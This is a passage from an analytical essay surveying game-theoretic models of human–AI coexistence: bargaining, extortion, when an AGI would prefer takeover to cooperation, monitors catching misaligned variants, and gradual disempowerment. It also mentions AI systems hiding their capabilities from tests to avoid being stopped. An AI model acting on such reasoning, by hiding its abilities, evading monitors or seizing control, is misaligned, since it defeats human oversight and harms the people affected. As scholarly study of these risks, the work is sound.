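Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right to keep running would be enough, because it would benefit AGIs at humans' expense and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. They add that property would give AGIs something to lose, so fines could deter them. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) similarly argues that an AI with roughly human abilities that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by trading openly than by stealing and risking deactivation.

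Wolfhart Totschnig's assurance game gives another reason for hope, because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to victory. Mossakowski and Grass find that game too static and suggest other kinds of equilibrium, including the Berge equilibrium, in which neither player can raise the other's payoff by changing only their own strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation meets this condition. But in the Cooperate–Guard game, both players choosing Guard also meets it, because a player who chooses Guard gets 3 whatever the other does.

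Mossakowski and Grass also suggest shared signals, such as a publicly negotiated constitution, so that each side knows what to expect from the other. In the Cooperate–Guard game, a signal to cooperate would work if each player were more than 60 percent confident that the other would follow it. Such signals seem more promising for AI in the near term than a Berge equilibrium, which requires both sides to understand and trust each other. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that current AI development does not meet those requirements.

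### What bargaining guarantees

Even if trade keeps the peace, it might not leave humans as well off as they were before AI. In bargaining theory, each side can count on getting only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the two sides failed to agree. Mohseni contrasts this with the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have without the other. For humans, that is life before AI. Their disagreement point can be much lower if AI could defeat them in a war or outbid them for land and energy.

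Extortion is an extreme case. In the discussion under Barnett's post, a critic imagines an AI that could profit from releasing a pandemic and demands money not to do so. If humans pay, both sides are better off than if the talks had failed, but humans are worse off than they would have been without the AI. The AI could also make a larger demand minutes later.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

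In Mohseni's model, humans and AI share one unit of resources. Humans with a share *x* get a payoff of 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.632. If AI raises *s* to 10, humans can get the same payoff with a tenth of the resources.

The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves toward its own goal per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that would remain without human support. If humans get enough to keep working, the AI achieves κ(1 − *x*). If it takes everything and works alone, it achieves κθ. An AI that cares nothing about humans will therefore give them less than 1 − θ of the resources. Let *x*ₕ be the share humans need to reach their baseline. If this is at least the share that keeps them working, both sides can do better than their baselines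 only when

θ < 1 − *x*ₕ.

In this example, the AI's independence has to be below 90 percent. The AI's capability cancels out of the condition, so humans could do well alongside an AI a thousand times as capable as they are if it still needed them enough. Comparative advantage ensures only that θ is below 1. The condition also limits the assurance game, because an indifferent AI prefers cooperation to taking everything only while human help is worth more to it than the share it gives up.

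The table assumes that humans need 5 percent of the resources to keep working and would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. The last two columns give human payoffs as percentages of the pre-AI payoff.

| AI's independence | Upper limit on the human share | Payoff at that limit | Payoff if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 157% | 62% |
| 80% | 20% | 137% | 62% |
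| 92% | 8% | 87% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | No agreement | 50% |

An AI that still needs humans but has nearly all the bargaining power gives them just enough to keep them working. If both sides had equal bargaining power and the AI were 50 percent independent, humans would get about 18 percent of the resources and live better than before AI. Dependence makes a good deal possible but doesn't ensure one. Mohseni sampled 16,384 combinations of parameters. Indifferent AI could have made a mutually beneficial deal in 62 percent of them but did so in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges sampled and are not probabilities.

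Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, but not above 1 − θ. This limit falls to zero as AI stops needing people, no matter how many systems compete. As a biological precedent, Mohseni mentions the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria after acquiring a pathway that made them unnecessary.

### Costs that humans can impose

Humans may still have leverage over an AI that doesn't need them if they can do it enough damage. Let γ be the AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full productivity. An indifferent AI leaves humans above their baseline only if

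(1 − θ) + γ > *x*ₕ.

If the AI is fully independent and humans need a tenth of the resources, the AI must stand to lose more than a tenth of its potential output if bargaining fails. If humans could destroy output worth 2, that would be 20 percent of the potential output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 2 percent at a capability of 100. To keep their leverage, humans would have to be able to do more damage as AI improved.

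Even if this worked, Mohseni would not call the relationship mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans. The AI would also have a reason to disarm them.

### How much the AI has to care

Once AI is fully independent, mutualism requires it to give some weight to human welfare. In Mohseni's model, an AI with alignment α gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. Leaving humans a tenth of the resources costs it κ/10 toward that goal and gives humans 0.632. For this to be better for the AI than keeping everything, α × 0.632 must exceed (1 − α) × κ/10. More generally, if humans get diminishing returns from resources, the required alignment is at least

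κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*),

where *b* is the human payoff before AI. The table gives this lower bound for the example, along with the exact requirement when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

| AI capability | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If the same human payoffs were expressed in numbers ten times as large, the bound at a capability of 100 would be 0.613 instead of 0.941. In any fixed units, though, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI's goal is insatiable, by which Mohseni means that the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to humans.

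### Halting the transition

Humans might bargain while they still have leverage, but a stronger AI may not keep the terms they obtain. Mohseni applies this commitment problem, which underlies Powell's model of war, to the choice of whether to halt AI progress.

In one of Mohseni's examples, AI is at first 20 percent independent. If it is indifferent to humans, bargaining gives humans about 62 percent of the resources and a payoff of 0.84. In the next period, AI would be 50 times as capable, and humans would produce more with the same resources. Humans could then get the same payoff from 19 percent of the resources, while the AI's output would rise from 0.76 to about 81. But if the AI would also be fully independent, humans expect bargaining to fail and leave them with a payoff of 0.13. They halt the transition, so both sides miss gains they could have shared.

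A binding promise of slightly more than 19 percent would solve the problem, but humans would need a way to enforce it against a far more capable AI. Mohseni recommends building such a mechanism early, because its terms will reflect each side's bargaining power when they agree on it.

Partial alignment can make humans more likely to halt progress wastefully. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power in this example. Without alignment, humans halted progress wastefully in 65 percent of cases. With the degree of alignment, α, at 0.8, they did so in 86 percent, because the AI gave them all the resources in the first period and they had more to lose. The problem disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

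Humans also have to know when to stop an AI. If they stop every AI that tests show to be highly capable, even a well-aligned system has a reason to hide its abilities. A system that seemed weak in tests could then be highly capable, and one caught hiding its abilities could still be well aligned.

### Variants that keep more

When AI systems compete, those that care about humans may lose ground. In Mohseni's model, aligned variants leave humans a share *a* of their resources, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each type spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take a fraction σ of its resources, so misaligned variants can invade when σ*q* is less than *a*. If aligned variants leave humans a tenth of their resources and monitors take half the resources of each misaligned variant they detect, they have to detect at least 20 percent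 of misaligned variants to prevent an invasion.

Monitoring is more fragile when the monitors come from the same AI population, because detection then falls as misaligned variants spread. If *q*₀ is the detection rate when everyone is aligned, misaligned variants die out only while their share of the population is below

1 − *a*/(σ*q*₀).

This tipping point is 78 percent when *q*₀ is 90 percent, and 33 percent when *q*₀ is 30 percent. Greater generosity also lowers the tipping point, as it does for Chassang's norm enforcers. Monitors from outside the population would avoid the tipping point if their detection rate stayed high enough.

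One very well-aligned AI would not be enough. When several AI systems care about humans, each would rather have another system support them. The systems that care less keep more of their resources and grow faster. In Mohseni's model, if even one system with resources is too poorly aligned, the human share eventually falls until humans are only as well off as before AI, or worse off.

### Who has the leverage

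AI may need human help without having to give much in return. Suppose two identical countries can each supply all the chips that AI needs. If one asks for more than it would get without a deal, the other can undercut it. Mohseni shows that both countries end up no better off than they would be without a deal, however much the AI needs chips. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, meaning something AI needs and cannot get elsewhere.

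In another example, the 5 percent of people who control such an input stay above their baseline until AI is 92 percent independent, even if it cares nothing about them. The rest of humanity needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when AI is only 50 percent independent. This gap comes from assuming that most people have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power and potential losses as the small group, they would need no alignment at 50 percent independence.

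The example still shows a risk in plans to control AI through chips and data centers. These plans could preserve leverage only for the group that controls the hardware, and most humans' welfare would then depend on how that group treated them.

### What the two stability tests cover

Mohseni distinguishes two senses of stability, persistence as AI capability rises and resistance to rare misaligned variants, which need different tests. In the main illustration of the first, *s* is 3, so humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as before AI. An indifferent AI offers less than that once it is about 34 percent independent. A deal that gives humans at least a third remains possible until the AI is 67 percent independent, but the AI's growing bargaining power prevents such a deal earlier.

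Mohseni also combines the two tests in a simulation. When the mixture of variants stays fixed, average human welfare falls below the baseline 75 percent of the way along the path. With fast selection among variants, it falls below at 29 percent.

Neither test covers recurring disturbances. Suppose there are 100 AI systems with a tipping point of 78 percent. It takes about 78 mistakes to overturn alignment but only about 22 to restore it, so alignment should prevail in the long run if mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions. But mistakes may erase concern for humans more often than they create it, and a shared update could make nearly all the systems misaligned at once.

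Neither test measures how long mutualism would last or whether it would return after a collapse. The test along a path also assumes that the two sides reach a new bargain as soon as their circumstances change. Old contracts and laws might protect humans for a while or prevent them from responding in time.

### Objections and replies

Whether AI needs near-perfect alignment depends on whether its goals are insatiable. When the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, 42 percent of the combinations in Mohseni's sample required an alignment of at least 0.9. None did when that value stayed fixed. Mohseni replies that people may also want to be able to correct AI, which could threaten even a modest goal. This reply justifies some alignment, but not near-perfect alignment. For example, suppose that control accounts for half of human welfare, and that an AI with nearly all the bargaining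 power has fully achieved its goal. Its alignment must be at least 0.5 if full human control means a 50 percent chance of correction, and at least 0.67 if it means certain correction.

A related objection is that with economic growth, supporting humans will take a very small share of resources. If human productivity, *s*, always equaled AI capability, the lower bound in the table would stay at 0.613. But if *s* stopped rising at 100 because people need some land, food and energy, the bound would be 0.994 when AI capability reached 10,000. Growth can therefore postpone the problem, but an indifferent AI still has no reason to give up even a small share of resources to support humans.

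Mohseni cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If it wants nothing that humans have, they remain as well off as before even when bargaining fails. Mohseni accepts this, although the relationship is then no longer mutualism. This is probably the paper's most important concession for people's welfare. The argument depends on AI not competing for the resources people need, because an AI that raised the price of energy could leave them poorer without attacking anyone.

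Others expect institutions to protect humans whatever AI systems want. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, people's welfare depends on whoever controls it. If AI systems act for themselves, Salib and Goldstein's proposed rights support peace only while an AI gains more from trade than from defecting. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans.

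Laws could bind even those AIs, but Mohseni says the enforcer would then have to be another AI that cares about humans, or a constraint within the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. This reply depends partly on how alignment is defined. An AI built to enforce one treaty might be much easier to check than one meant to care about human welfare in general, even if both count as aligned. Institutions could therefore change the kind of alignment people need, even if they don't replace it.

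### Whether there is peace at all

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov asks when an AGI would prefer confrontation to peace. In the model, the AGI earns 1 per period until humans shut it down. It can instead take control at a one-time cost and earn 1 in every later period. Suppose it values each period at 99 percent of the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 and takeover is worth 99 minus its cost, so takeover is better for the AGI if it costs less than about 49.

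Saklakov argues that peace is not stable if an AGI would lose nothing by confronting humans, because humans who expect an attack will strike first. This follows if the AGI would gain from confrontation. If it would do equally well either way, peace is still an equilibrium under the paper's payoffs, though not a strict one.

In the model, takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown and an attempt reduced the AGI's payoff by 1, the AGI would need more than a 52 percent chance of success. The model also has a fixed risk of shutdown, although humans can change that risk. If they reduced it to 0.1 percent per period, cooperation would be worth about 91, and even a takeover that was sure to succeed would be worthwhile only if the attempt reduced the AGI's payoff by less than about 8.

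Saklakov's AGI also loses no productivity by removing humans from control. If it were only 50 percent independent in Mohseni's sense, a takeover would halve its output and be worth at most 49.5, so it would prefer peace even if takeover were free and certain to succeed. But an AI with that much independence and nearly all the bargaining power could still leave humans with only 62 percent of their pre-AI payoff.

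## Which test suits which arrangement

A trade agreement and a world government would fail for different reasons, so no single test can show whether both would last. For each of five arrangements, the table lists the disturbance that seems most likely to end it, a test that covers this disturbance, and what someone would have to measure to run the test. The last column lists the test that most easily misleads. These matches are judgments, and anyone who expects a different disturbance would need a different test.

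| Arrangement | Most likely disturbance | Fitting test | Quantity to measure | Test that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | AI outgrows human oversight | Whether oversight keeps up while AI improves | Share of important AI decisions that people can check and reverse | Recovery from one small failure |
| Exchange between separate populations | A shift in bargaining power | Whether both sides would keep some deal at every stage of the shift | What each side would get without a deal | ESS in a single population |
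| Close human–AI integration | Loss of human skills | Whether human abilities recover when AI is unavailable | Human performance without AI, and the time needed to restore it | Structural stability |
| One dominant power | A failure that reaches every part at once, or a reinterpreted goal | Exit time | Total hazard from all causes, and how fast it falls | Resistance to invasion by rivals |
| Competing AIs without human leverage | Repeated mutations that weaken concern for humans | Long-run shares and exit times at realistic mutation rates | Mutation rates in each direction, and the number of independent causes | ESS |

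Human control lasts only as long as people can check and correct what AI systems do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is dynamically unstable, because AI produces ever more work that needs checking while human oversight is slow to expand. The junior jobs in which people learn to check that work may also disappear. As the earlier safeguards example showed, a good record of fixing small failures is weak evidence that control will last when AI improves quickly. AI reviewers may not make up for the shortage of human oversight, because they can share the blind spots of the systems they check. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, together they miss only 1 percent, but two copies of one model might miss nearly the same 10 percent.

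For exchange, the main question is whether some deal exists that both sides would keep as their bargaining power changes, not how much they gain from trade. Mossakowski and Grass connect this to Kant's distinction between an armistice, which rests on prudence, and peace, which rests on a binding duty. Kant thought the first was unstable without the second. Most of the bargaining models test for an armistice. If AI systems did act from duty, the models would have to include that duty in the systems' preferences, as Mohseni does with alignment. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) calculated for a single population is misleading here because it can classify an even mixture of Hawks and Doves as stable, although two separate populations tend to move away from that mixture.

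In close integration, people and AI systems work and think together so constantly that neither does well alone. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected 21 percent fewer of the growths called adenomas once they had to work without it. In the paper's model, human ability holds up until AI capability reaches a critical level and then collapses. The paper calls the resulting dependence an absorbing state but describes recovery as extremely slow, not impossible, so the dependence is metastable in the terms used here. Doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most human ability in the model, and occasional AI failures help because they force people to practice. An integrated system could perform well for years while its people lost the ability to work alone, and the only way to find out is to switch the AI off for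 a while.

A dominant power has no rivals, so testing whether rivals could invade it misses the most likely causes of its end. The hazards discussed under lock-in are hard to estimate because there would be only one such power, and it could fail only once. Researchers would have to rely on rehearsals and on failures of individual parts, which may not show how the parts fail together.

When AIs compete and humans have no leverage, the ESS test is too easy to pass. Chassang's norm enforcers pass it, yet selfish farms prevail in the long run if mutations in both directions are equally common. Long-run shares are not enough on their own, because a population may take far too long to reach them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) treats the risk of settling on a bad equilibrium as separate from misalignment, because the equilibrium a group of AI systems reaches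 depends on more than the quality of each system. If AIs still need humans for repairs, the quantity to compare is average logarithmic growth over both normal times and disasters, as in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

### The claim that only partnership can last

One argument for close integration is that partnership is the only structurally stable attractor for futures that include humans. The argument involves a comparison of five regimes.

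| Regime | Relationship | Why it supposedly fails or lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | AI and humans are in conflict | One side wins, which leads to another regime |
| Slave | AI is a powerful tool under human command | Owners who delegate more outcompete the others, so control erodes |
| Isolated mind | AI only gives advice from a sealed environment | Strict isolation makes it less useful, and under loose isolation its advice steers society anyway |
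| God | AI governs and humans depend on it | Humans lose all leverage, and nothing protects them |
| Partner | AI is part of human institutions and everyday thinking | Neither side can steer or survive without the other |

The main precedent is mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria that became permanent parts of larger cells. Advocates of this arrangement also argue that a brain can coordinate a body for a long time only if its signals suit the cells that receive them. To keep humans and AI dependent on each other, they would require several human-supervised systems to approve any use of money, weapons or infrastructure. They would also train AI so that it can't do well without regular human feedback, and keep many competing AI systems in use.

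The biological comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. *Monocercomonoides*, Mohseni's example, lost its mitochondria once it no longer needed them. Mitochondria have lasted a very long time in other cells, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live independently. If humans were in the mitochondria's position, the relationship could last without leaving them much say in it.

A more serious problem is that the argument against the slave regime also applies to partnership. If competition rewards owners who delegate more to AI, it should also reward those who drop the requirement for human approval. If approval reduced a company's growth from 10 to 9 percent a year, an otherwise identical company without it would be about 2.5 times as large after a century. Partnership could survive this pressure if human approval made companies more productive, or if someone enforced the requirement.

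In this argument, the god regime fails for a different reason. It may be stable from the AI's point of view, but it is rejected partly because humans would no longer be meaningful participants. That is a good reason to avoid the regime, but it has no bearing on how long the regime would last. If only futures in which humans share power count as including humans, partnership wins largely by definition.

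A proof that partnership is unique would need a state space, meaning a list of every arrangement that could arise. The five regimes omit some, such as trade between separate populations and a world in which different countries have different regimes. The proof would also need an adjustment rule for how one arrangement turns into another. Finally, it would have to show that, from any starting point with humans in it, this rule leads either to partnership or to a future without humans.

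Showing that four regimes are unstable does not prove that the fifth is stable. In rock–paper–scissors, all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors are unstable, but the population can cycle forever instead of reaching a stable fourth state. Human–AI relations might likewise alternate between conflict and control. Chakraborty's theorem on coexistence does exclude every rival equilibrium, but only by assuming that society always moves in the direction that raises a common score. Structural stability covers only slight changes to a model, so it is the wrong term for an arrangement that survives as AI becomes far more capable than humans.

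### How many arrangements patient players can sustain

Uniqueness is particularly hard to prove when the same players deal with each other many times, because of the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that if two players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both more than their minimax. With more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out punishments.

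In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. The minimax payoff is 2, because a player who defects always gets at least 2. The table shows four of the many patterns that humans and AI could settle into in this game.

| Pattern | Human average | AI average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
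| Humans always cooperate, and AI defects in the second and fourth of every five rounds | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AI always cooperates, and humans defect in the second and fourth of every five rounds | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 2 |

All four patterns are equilibria if both sides value each round at least 90 percent as much as the one before, and if any departure from the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. In the second pattern, if humans refused to cooperate in a round when AI defects, they would gain 1 immediately but then get only 2 in every later round, which is worse for them than continuing. The threat of permanent defection is credible because neither side can gain by cooperating alone once both have begun to defect. The equal pattern requires less patience than the unequal ones, since it is an equilibrium whenever each round is worth at least half as much as the one before.

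So patience can support cooperation, but it can also support a lopsided arrangement in which humans do only slightly better than they would in permanent conflict. If AI becomes able to hold humans to a lower minimax payoff, arrangements that are worse for humans also become possible equilibria. A known final round can remove this range of outcomes, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would defect in the last round, and so in every round before it. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a fixed end, slight doubt about whether the other player is fully rational is enough to restore approximately the same range.

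Being an equilibrium is a weak test, since there can be many equilibria. Stochastic stability often selects just one, but which one depends on the adjustment rule and the mutations, as it did in the case of all-Guard, so anyone who claims uniqueness has to specify both.

Another objection is that the future of humans and AI is not one game repeated forever. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) discusses games whose payoffs change with players' actions. Dutta's folk theorem for such games assumes that the long-run payoffs players can achieve do not depend on where they start. Human extinction or a permanent AI takeover would violate this assumption, so the theorem can't describe the whole future. But irreversible actions can lead to several different outcomes that all last forever, so the objection doesn't support uniqueness.

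### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose their influence without a war or a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if elections and markets continue.

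This claim is about changing payoffs, not invasion by a rare variant. Suppose that people supply 90 percent of a government's revenue and would withhold half of their contribution if it ignored them. Listening to them costs 10 percent of revenue. Ignoring them would save that 10 percent but lose 45 percent, so the government listens. As AI supplies more of the revenue, the loss from ignoring people shrinks. Once people supply less than 20 percent, the loss is smaller than the cost of listening, and the government gains by ignoring them. The same officials may be in charge throughout, with the same goals. An invasion test at a human share of 90 percent, or even 30 percent, would show that an unresponsive government does worse than a responsive one, but not that this would reverse as the human share fell.

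The example also shows why the loss could be hard to reverse. If people's unions and political parties decayed while the government ignored them, people might be able to withhold only a quarter of their contribution. The government would then have no reason to listen again until the human share rose above 40 percent. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar threshold. As governments attend to visible crises and delegate more to AI, people lose the capacity to contest decisions, and below some level no institution has a reason to restore it. In Sahoo's simulations, people reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if they can formally contest decisions and governments must give some attention to high-impact problems. These estimates depend on the model's assumed decay rates, so they are not forecasts.

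Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People would notice what was happening, disagree about its meaning and organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have already gone on strike for protection from AI. The workers AI now displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

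The critique shows that a model of disempowerment should include resistance in its adjustment rule, but not that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that governments might suppress it and end up stronger, and that the paper does not specify when each mechanism would be decisive. The kind of resistance matters a great deal. In the government example, if people organized well enough to withhold 80 percent of their contribution, the government would keep listening until the human share fell to 12.5 percent. If the share kept falling, the government would still eventually stop listening. But if people used their remaining leverage to secure ownership of AI systems that supplied 30 percent of revenue, and could still withhold half of that revenue, the government would have a lasting reason to listen.

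*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an earlier post by a *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthor, answers part of this objection. It describes people who, when told that AI will weaken workers, reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state will need its citizens less, they put their hopes in culture or democratic institutions. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the same decline in reliance on humans weakens all of these protections together. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the protections as independent. It is less convincing against the claim that a movement could succeed by acting early, while employers and governments still need people. The dispute depends largely on whether people organize before they lose their leverage and whether they secure something that keeps its value afterward.

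*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the separate problem that the theory assumes institutions now serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, the theory's conclusions and the policies based on them need to be reconsidered. In the government example, people who could withhold only 20 percent of their contribution would lose their influence when their share of revenue fell to 50 percent, long before it reached 20 percent.

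### One label for many states

"Human control" of AI can mean supervision by elected parliaments, a single company, or a dictator. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is a matter of degree and depends on who has it and at what level. A government might control its AI systems while most citizens have no control over the government. People could also lose control of small decisions but keep control of large ones. They could even lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted something they relied on.

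Broad labels can reverse a comparison of how long arrangements last. Suppose each version of human control has a 10 percent chance of ending in any decade, and another version replaces it nine times out of ten. Each version lasts a century on average, but human control of some kind lasts 1,000 years on average, because its chance of ending altogether is only 1 percent per decade. Suppose also that one precisely described form of partnership has a 2 percent chance of ending per decade, so it lasts 500 years on average. Human control then seems twice as durable as this partnership, although the partnership lasts five times as long as any particular version of human control.

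This comparison is fair if someone cares only that some humans stay in charge, but not if they care which humans do. Arrangements with the same label can also differ greatly in welfare. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the equal pattern and the one that gives humans 2.2 and AI 3.4 could both be called partnership, since humans and AI each do better than they would in conflict. A claim that partnership is stable might be true of only one of these patterns.

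The rows of the first table are just as coarse, so a test of "human control" or "exchange" should begin by choosing one version. A company's control over AI might end with a single stolen password, while a system that requires several governments to agree might survive the theft but fail to keep up with AI. If versions differ in their hazards, no single hazard applies to the whole category, and an arrangement's expected lifetime depends on which version people start with and how easily they can move to another.

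A numerical scale helps only partly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence over what AI does), but notes that the score doesn't show how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. If the score were an average over people, 0.1 could mean that everyone had a little influence or that a tenth of the population had all of it. A low score also doesn't establish that disempowerment is permanent. Under the paper's definition, people must also have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining influence. A society that scored 0.1 for a decade and then rebuilt its institutions would have been through a severe disturbance, but one that could never rebuild them would have entered an absorbing state.
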